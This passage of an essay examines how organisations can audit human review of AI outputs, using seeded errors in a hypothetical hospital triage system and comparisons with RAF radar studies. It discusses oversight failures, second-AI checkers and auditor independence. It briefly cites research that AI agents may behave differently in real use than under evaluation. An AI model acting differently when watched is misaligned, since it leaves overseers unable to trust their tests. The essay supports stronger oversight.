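The evidence for training is weak, although organisations often choose it because it is easy to arrange. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials involving 616 journal reviewers and found that workshops, mentoring and other kinds of training did not improve the quality of their reports. Results varied widely between trials, so some kinds of training may still help. Training is also more promising if reviewers lack a specific piece of knowledge, as Fighter Command's filterers did when they misread definite heights.

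A better display looks more promising for the hospital's nurses. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the task's presentation on screen both affected how well they detected errors. The hospital could put the relevant passages of the referral letter next to the AI's category, so that nurses would not have to open another window. This would not help if the AI also chose the passages and left out the important one, so some of the seeds should test for that.

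The hospital could also have a second AI check the first. This could work well, since the best models found many of the errors planted in medical papers. But Hamroun's four models differed so much that the hospital would have to test its chosen model on its own planted errors and measure the model's false-alarm rate. It should also check whether the second AI misses the same letters as the nurses, because if so, it would add little.

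Sometimes no improvement to review will be enough. Suppose the hospital decides that no more than 5 of the 40 errors may get through. Even if selection, spotting and correction all improved to 90 per cent, about 11 errors would still get through. All three stages would have to reach about 96 per cent to meet the target.

The hospital would then have to reduce the danger before any letter reached a nurse. It could require the developer to improve the AI. If the AI made half as many serious mistakes, and the nurses caught the same share of them as now, about 13 would get through instead of 27. To get the same result through review alone, the hospital would have to double the share of mistakes it stopped. It could also limit the AI to referrals where a delay would do little harm, or stop using it to sort letters.

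To make that choice, the hospital needs to know how well the nurses would do without the AI. The auditors can find out by giving the nurses some of the urgent letters with no category or summary attached. If the nurses recognise many more of these as urgent than they do with the AI's suggestions, the suggestions may be making them worse at the job.

The nurses may still be worth keeping at the desk even if review cannot meet the target, but the hospital should not use their presence to argue that the AI is safe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm that they have no power to prevent. The hospital would make this mistake if it blamed a nurse for one of the 16 errors that never reached the desk.

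### Changing one stage and testing again

Suppose the hospital chooses the new display because it can introduce one without hiring anyone. It should not change the selection rule in the same month, or it will have trouble telling which change had an effect. It can give the new display to two nurses, chosen at random, and let the other two keep the old one for a few weeks. If all four improve, the cause is probably something else, such as practice with seeded errors. With only two nurses in each group, differences between individuals could still distort the result, so the groups should swap displays halfway through.

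The second test needs fresh seeds because the nurses may remember the old ones. The fresh seeds also have to be as difficult as the old ones. The easiest way to arrange this is to write all the seeds before the audit begins and divide them at random into one set for each test.

The size of the second test depends on how much improvement the hospital expects. The hospital needs about 60 seeds before the change and 60 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70 to 90 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent, it needs about 290 before and 290 after, and each set would take more than 14 weeks at twenty seeds a week. The longer test is not worth running if such a small improvement would not justify the cost of the new display.

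The auditors should repeat the measurements for the other stages. If the nurses spot more errors, the specialists will receive more flags, and the share that they and the clerk correct in time may fall from 80 per cent. If the nurses spot 90 per cent of errors, a drop in that share to about 62 per cent would wipe out the hospital's gain.

The hospital will also have to test again when the AI changes. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that companies specify in advance what should trigger a new validation, and a new version of the model is an obvious trigger. The new version may make fewer mistakes, but of kinds that the nurses find harder to spot, so the auditors will have to write new seeds based on the mistakes it makes.

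## Where does the comparison with radar fail?

The invented hospital was fairly easy to audit. Two specialists could agree on whether a letter justified an urgent appointment, the nurses could recognise most errors once they read the full letter, and the managers wanted to know how many errors went unnoticed. The RAF had similar advantages when it studied Chain Home. Many organisations that use AI lack at least one of these advantages, and an AI model also differs from a radar set in ways that could make the method fail.

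### Tasks with no agreed answer

A station's bearing might be 14 degrees out, but the aircraft had a real position, and on a test flight the scientists knew its course. Someone auditing human review of AI outputs often has only an expert's opinion to check it against, and the expert may be wrong.

Physicists ran into this problem in October 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, with specialists supplying both the problems and the answers. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was at first marked wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

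Conditions were nearly ideal for a reliable answer key. The researchers had asked for problems with solutions that were easy to check, and used numerical answers to avoid disputes over notation. Even so, they later found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so they had to accept more than one answer. They also discovered the specialists' errors only because Astra disagreed. If the AI and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer.

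A faulty answer key penalises the best reviewers most. Suppose 10 of an auditor's 100 seeded errors are correct outputs. A perfect reviewer would flag only the other 90 and score 90 per cent, while a reviewer who shared the auditor's misunderstanding could score 100 per cent.

Nobody could confirm the height of a bomber that the RAF's fighters never found, but the scientists still learned a great deal from the cases they could check. Auditors can do the same if two experts independently write the answer to each seed and re-examine every seed that a reviewer disputes. Auditors may have to drop the cases that the experts can't settle, but those are probably the hardest ones, so dropping them will make review look better than it is.

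Some tasks have no right answer. Two good editors can disagree about whether a sound paper is important enough for their journal. Auditors could still test an editor's consistency by presenting the same case twice, but an editor can be consistent and still judge badly. They could also check whether the editor saw the relevant evidence and whether decisions took effect in time. They couldn't calculate a hit rate, so the objection succeeds for tasks like this.

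### Errors unlike the planted ones

Auditors can seed only the kinds of error they have thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a related complaint that research on human oversight consists largely of theory and of controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks. They study software agents, whose mistakes can pass silently into a working product. An audit that plants one dangerous command at a time would not test whether developers notice such mistakes.

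The RAF's test flights had the same weakness. Flying an aircraft on a set course helped the scientists measure bearing errors, but it could not reproduce the mass raids of 1940, so they had to study those in other ways.

Auditors can estimate how much the problem matters by having specialists reread a random sample of real outputs. Suppose the seeds resemble 80 per cent of the real errors that the specialists find, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the seeds. Reviewers then catch between 56 per cent of all real errors, if they miss every error unlike the seeds, and 76 per cent, if they catch every such error. The true figure may fall outside this range if there are also errors that the specialists cannot recognise.

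Seeding can therefore show convincingly that review is weak, but a good case that review is strong requires varied, realistic seeds checked against real mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with a subtle one. A score of 95 per cent on equally obvious seeds would be weak evidence that reviewers catch subtle errors.

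### An AI that is better than its reviewer

Fighter Command could improve its operators with practice, training and better procedures. These methods may not help a reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI, however much time and information the reviewer has.

Commenting on research papers may already be such a task. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. These reviews were unusually good, and 88 per cent of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the ones they received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

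King and Worthington chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the main judge so that no model would grade its own developer's work. According to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs without knowing that an AI had written any of the reviews. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI's review every time and that the editors chose it in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

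Critics have focused on how the reviews were judged. Li objects that AI models think alike, and that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to assess the scientific depth of the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, sees strong indications that the editors were not experts in the papers' fields. He also writes that an AI devised the criteria for comparing the reviews, whereas Dolan describes them as seven areas that rapidPeer itself evaluates.

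*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that AI models agree with each other more than with people. In the study, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, on about 8,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. This second result is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it looks, because the people who decided which papers to accept had read the human reviews and may have followed them.

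To address some of this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI's reviews kept their advantage. They also gave GPT-5.5 the full papers, and it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was responding only to style, but two models could still make the same mistake about what matters in a paper. The editors' judgements avoid that problem, though they cover only ten pairs.

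The result is probably right about comments meant to help authors. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, so he had little reason to make its reviewers look bad, and even Erz agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers. But King and Worthington did not measure whether the comments improved the papers, and Turner points out that their results do not cover peer review's other purpose, helping editors decide what to publish.

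The study compared people with an AI, rather than asking people to check an AI's work. An expert who is less accurate than an AI can still be a useful checker if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a physicist solves 94 per cent of a set of problems correctly, an AI solves 98 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the AI about three times in four, so a physicist who always overruled the AI would reduce accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent. But the physicist and the AI would disagree on only about 8 per cent of the problems, and these would include nearly all of the AI's mistakes. Someone who worked through those problems again could correct most of those mistakes.

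This kind of check is expensive because the physicist has to solve every problem first. Each problem might take a day, while Astra's average cost was under $3 a problem. An organisation could afford the check for a small sample or for its most important decisions, but not for everything.

Another reply is that a second AI could do the checking or help the reviewer. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that gave human reviewers AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that 27 per cent of the reviewers who received AI feedback updated their reviews, in what appears to be the same experiment. The Stanford article concludes that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people.

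Relying on the second AI alone is harder to justify. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that someone must verify the verifier too, and that a person who approves its results without doing so is certifying something nobody has reviewed. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored papers 0.45 points higher on average after a language model had rewritten them without improving the science. Auditors could test a second AI on seeded errors much as they test people, and for far less money, but the test would cover only errors that experts understand well enough to plant.

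*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three kinds of effective oversight, from least to most demanding: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its individual errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A reviewer who can no longer do either of the last two may still be able to take over when the AI fails.

The objection therefore limits an audit's ability to fix problems more than its ability to find them. By comparing the AI alone, the reviewers alone and the two together, auditors can establish that review no longer adds anything. Fighter Command's scientists reached a similar conclusion when they gave up on using the filter room to direct fighters over France.

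### Results that arrive too late

King and Worthington posted their paper on 22 October 2026. Chandra and colleagues report that Anthropic had introduced a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, a month earlier. An audit of human reviewers could go out of date just as quickly, because a new model may make different mistakes.

Chain Home changed during the studies too. The RAF added low-level stations, replaced equipment and retrained its staff, and the scientists kept up by staying at headquarters and continuing to measure. The hospital could also keep measuring, using its twenty seeds a week. If the developer replaced the model every 12 weeks, the hospital would have 100 seeds after five weeks, enough for a reasonable estimate of the nurses' hit rate, with seven weeks left to use the result.

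However, the audit would have trouble testing remedies. It would detect a large improvement within six weeks, but it would need 29 weeks to detect a rise in the hit rate from 70 to 80 per cent, and by then the hospital would be using its third model. Some findings would still hold after a change of model, for example if the audit found that nobody is at the desk between five and six o'clock.

The amount of work can also grow faster than an organisation can hire reviewers. Naito models this for institutions that have to accept material from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Let *g* be the yearly growth in review work, *s* the reviewers' initial capacity divided by the initial work, and *a* the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity. The work exceeds the reviewers' capacity after *t* years, where

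(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s* × (1 + *a* × *t*)

Suppose an office starts with 50 per cent more capacity than it needs, and the work grows by 30 per cent a year. Without hiring, it runs out of capacity after about a year and a half. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it still runs out after about two years and four months, because the work grows by a larger amount each year while the number of hires stays the same.

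Naito's growth rates are assumptions, but sudden increases do happen. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. A hit rate measured in November might no longer have applied by late December. Continuous measurement is a good answer to the objection for a hospital, whose workload depends on how many patients it has. But at an office that anyone can flood with applications, it would mostly record the decline in the hit rate, and the office would also need a way to limit the applications it accepts.

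### An AI that responds to its reviewer

A radar set showed every operator the same echo, without explanation. An AI can explain its answer, reply to doubts and adjust its argument to the person asking. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI agents may behave differently in real use than in evaluations.

Seeded errors partly avoid the problem that an AI may behave differently under test, because they test the reviewer instead. But a seeded error is usually a fixed piece of text, and a reviewer who rejects a bad answer on the page might have accepted it after ten minutes of discussion with the AI that wrote it. If reviewers normally talk to the AI, their scores on fixed text may be too high, and the Chain Home studies do not show how to correct them.

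### Being watched and being blamed

People often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring them. If the audit prompted the hospital's nurses to open 80 per cent of the full letters instead of 60, their hit rate would rise from 70 to 80 per cent and might fall back after the auditors left. The auditors could detect this by comparing log entries from the audit with those from earlier weeks, but only if the hospital was already keeping a log.

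Reviewers may also concentrate on whatever the audit rewards. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when useful checks become universal requirements in scientific publishing, researchers become preoccupied with signalling rigour and neglect unrewarded work such as better theory. This is an argument about researchers, not a study of workers under observation, but nurses who knew that the seeds always concerned cancer might similarly spend less time on letters about the heart.

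Blame is the more serious danger. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which people took the blame for systems they only partly controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a **moral crumple zone** protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. A presidential commission recognised that the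 control room was badly designed and the problems were systemic, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough "except for human failures".

An audit could make this worse. If it produces a hit rate for every reviewer, managers who want someone to blame after an accident will be able to cite that rate, which will often be misleading because there are so few seeds per nurse.

But an audit of the whole review chain can also protect reviewers. Without one, the hospital's managers might have blamed the nurses for errors that never reached the desk. An inquiry that examined only the operators at Three Mile Island would have made a similar mistake.

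The outcome depends largely on rules the organisation sets before the audit. It can give managers results for the whole desk and give individual scores only to the reviewers themselves. According to the Air Ministry history, the RAF's daily reports also commented on stations rather than named operators. If managers reject such a rule, reviewers have good reason to refuse to take part, and the results would be unreliable even if they took part.

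### When a signature is enough

Dowding wanted to know when his system was wrong, because bombers would get through if it was. A company that uses AI may be content with a record that a person approved the output. It might even prefer not to have an accurate hit rate, since that would be awkward evidence in court.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that the rules encourage this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they rested on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people often can't. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes one practical reason from Ben Green, that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

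Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. An agency can answer critics of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, so requiring human oversight makes the algorithm look legitimate without fixing it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can shift responsibility to that person. Better oversight would not necessarily solve the problem, because it could give even more legitimacy to a system the agency should never have adopted.

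After an audit, a company could publish its reviewers' good hit rate to defend an AI that turns down benefit claims for bad reasons. The reviewers might catch 95 per cent of the cases where the AI misapplied the rules and still have no power to object to the rules.

A signature that prevents no harm is not effective oversight under the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but the definition cannot make a company measure whether its signatures prevent harm.

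Green's own remedy is a better reply. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to support its plans for human oversight with evidence, before the public reviews and approves the proposal. The agency would also have to track how often people override the algorithm once it is in use. An audit with seeded errors could supply much of that evidence, particularly since a count of overrides doesn't show which ones were right. Such an audit is compatible with Green's objection, which is to relying on untested oversight.

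Some companies might reply that a signature is enough if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that the total number of mistakes is what matters when they are very harmful. If an AI's error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent while its output grows from 1,000 decisions to 3,000, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 30. This is a fair warning, but the comparison should also count the mistakes that people would have made on the same 3,000 decisions. If the AI still makes fewer, the company may have a good case for using it without review, but it should make that case openly instead of claiming that a person checks the results.

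Better methods can't answer this objection, because the problem is motive. Companies do sometimes pay for unflattering tests. Anthropic measured how often people refused dangerous commands, though the result also supported its decision to replace most permission requests with a classifier. An organisation has a reason to want the truth about its errors when they harm the organisation itself. If they harm other people instead, someone outside will usually have to require the audit.

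### Who should audit, and with what access?

Fighter Command's scientists had excellent access but little independence from the command. An outside auditor is more independent but has less access. Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled to recruit developers from other companies because of confidentiality agreements, competition and the secrecy of the work, so most of their participants came from the researchers' own employer. Auditors who want to read the logs will probably meet more resistance than researchers who only asked for interviews, unless a contract or a law gives them access.

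Dividing the work would avoid some of these problems. Employees could watch the review desk and run the weekly seeds, because they know the work and are always there. An outside auditor could write a separate set of seeds, keep the answers secret, choose which real outputs to reread and publish the results. The organisation's reviewers and managers should not see the outside seeds in advance.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one whose seeds are too hard to catch. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of realistic seeds and 95 per cent of obvious ones, an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to use the obvious ones. A regulator, a major customer or an insurer would have less interest in a flattering result, so one of them should appoint the auditor or at least approve the seeds. The auditor should also not be the only judge of a remedy it recommended.

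To study the whole review chain, auditors would need:

- a sample of all the AI's outputs, including those that no reviewer saw;
- logs of what reviewers opened, changed and approved, and when;
- permission to put seeded errors into the real queue, with a reliable way to stop them;
- private interviews with reviewers;
- notice of any change to the model, the selection rule or the display;
- the ability to run the AI on test cases without a reviewer.

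Auditors would not need to inspect the model's inner workings, so a company could protect its most valuable secrets and still allow a full audit of human review. Patients' records and private source code also need protection, so auditors should expect to sign confidentiality agreements. Those agreements should cover the records but let the auditors publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and a description of the seeds. The six AI companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 could include that permission in their first contracts.
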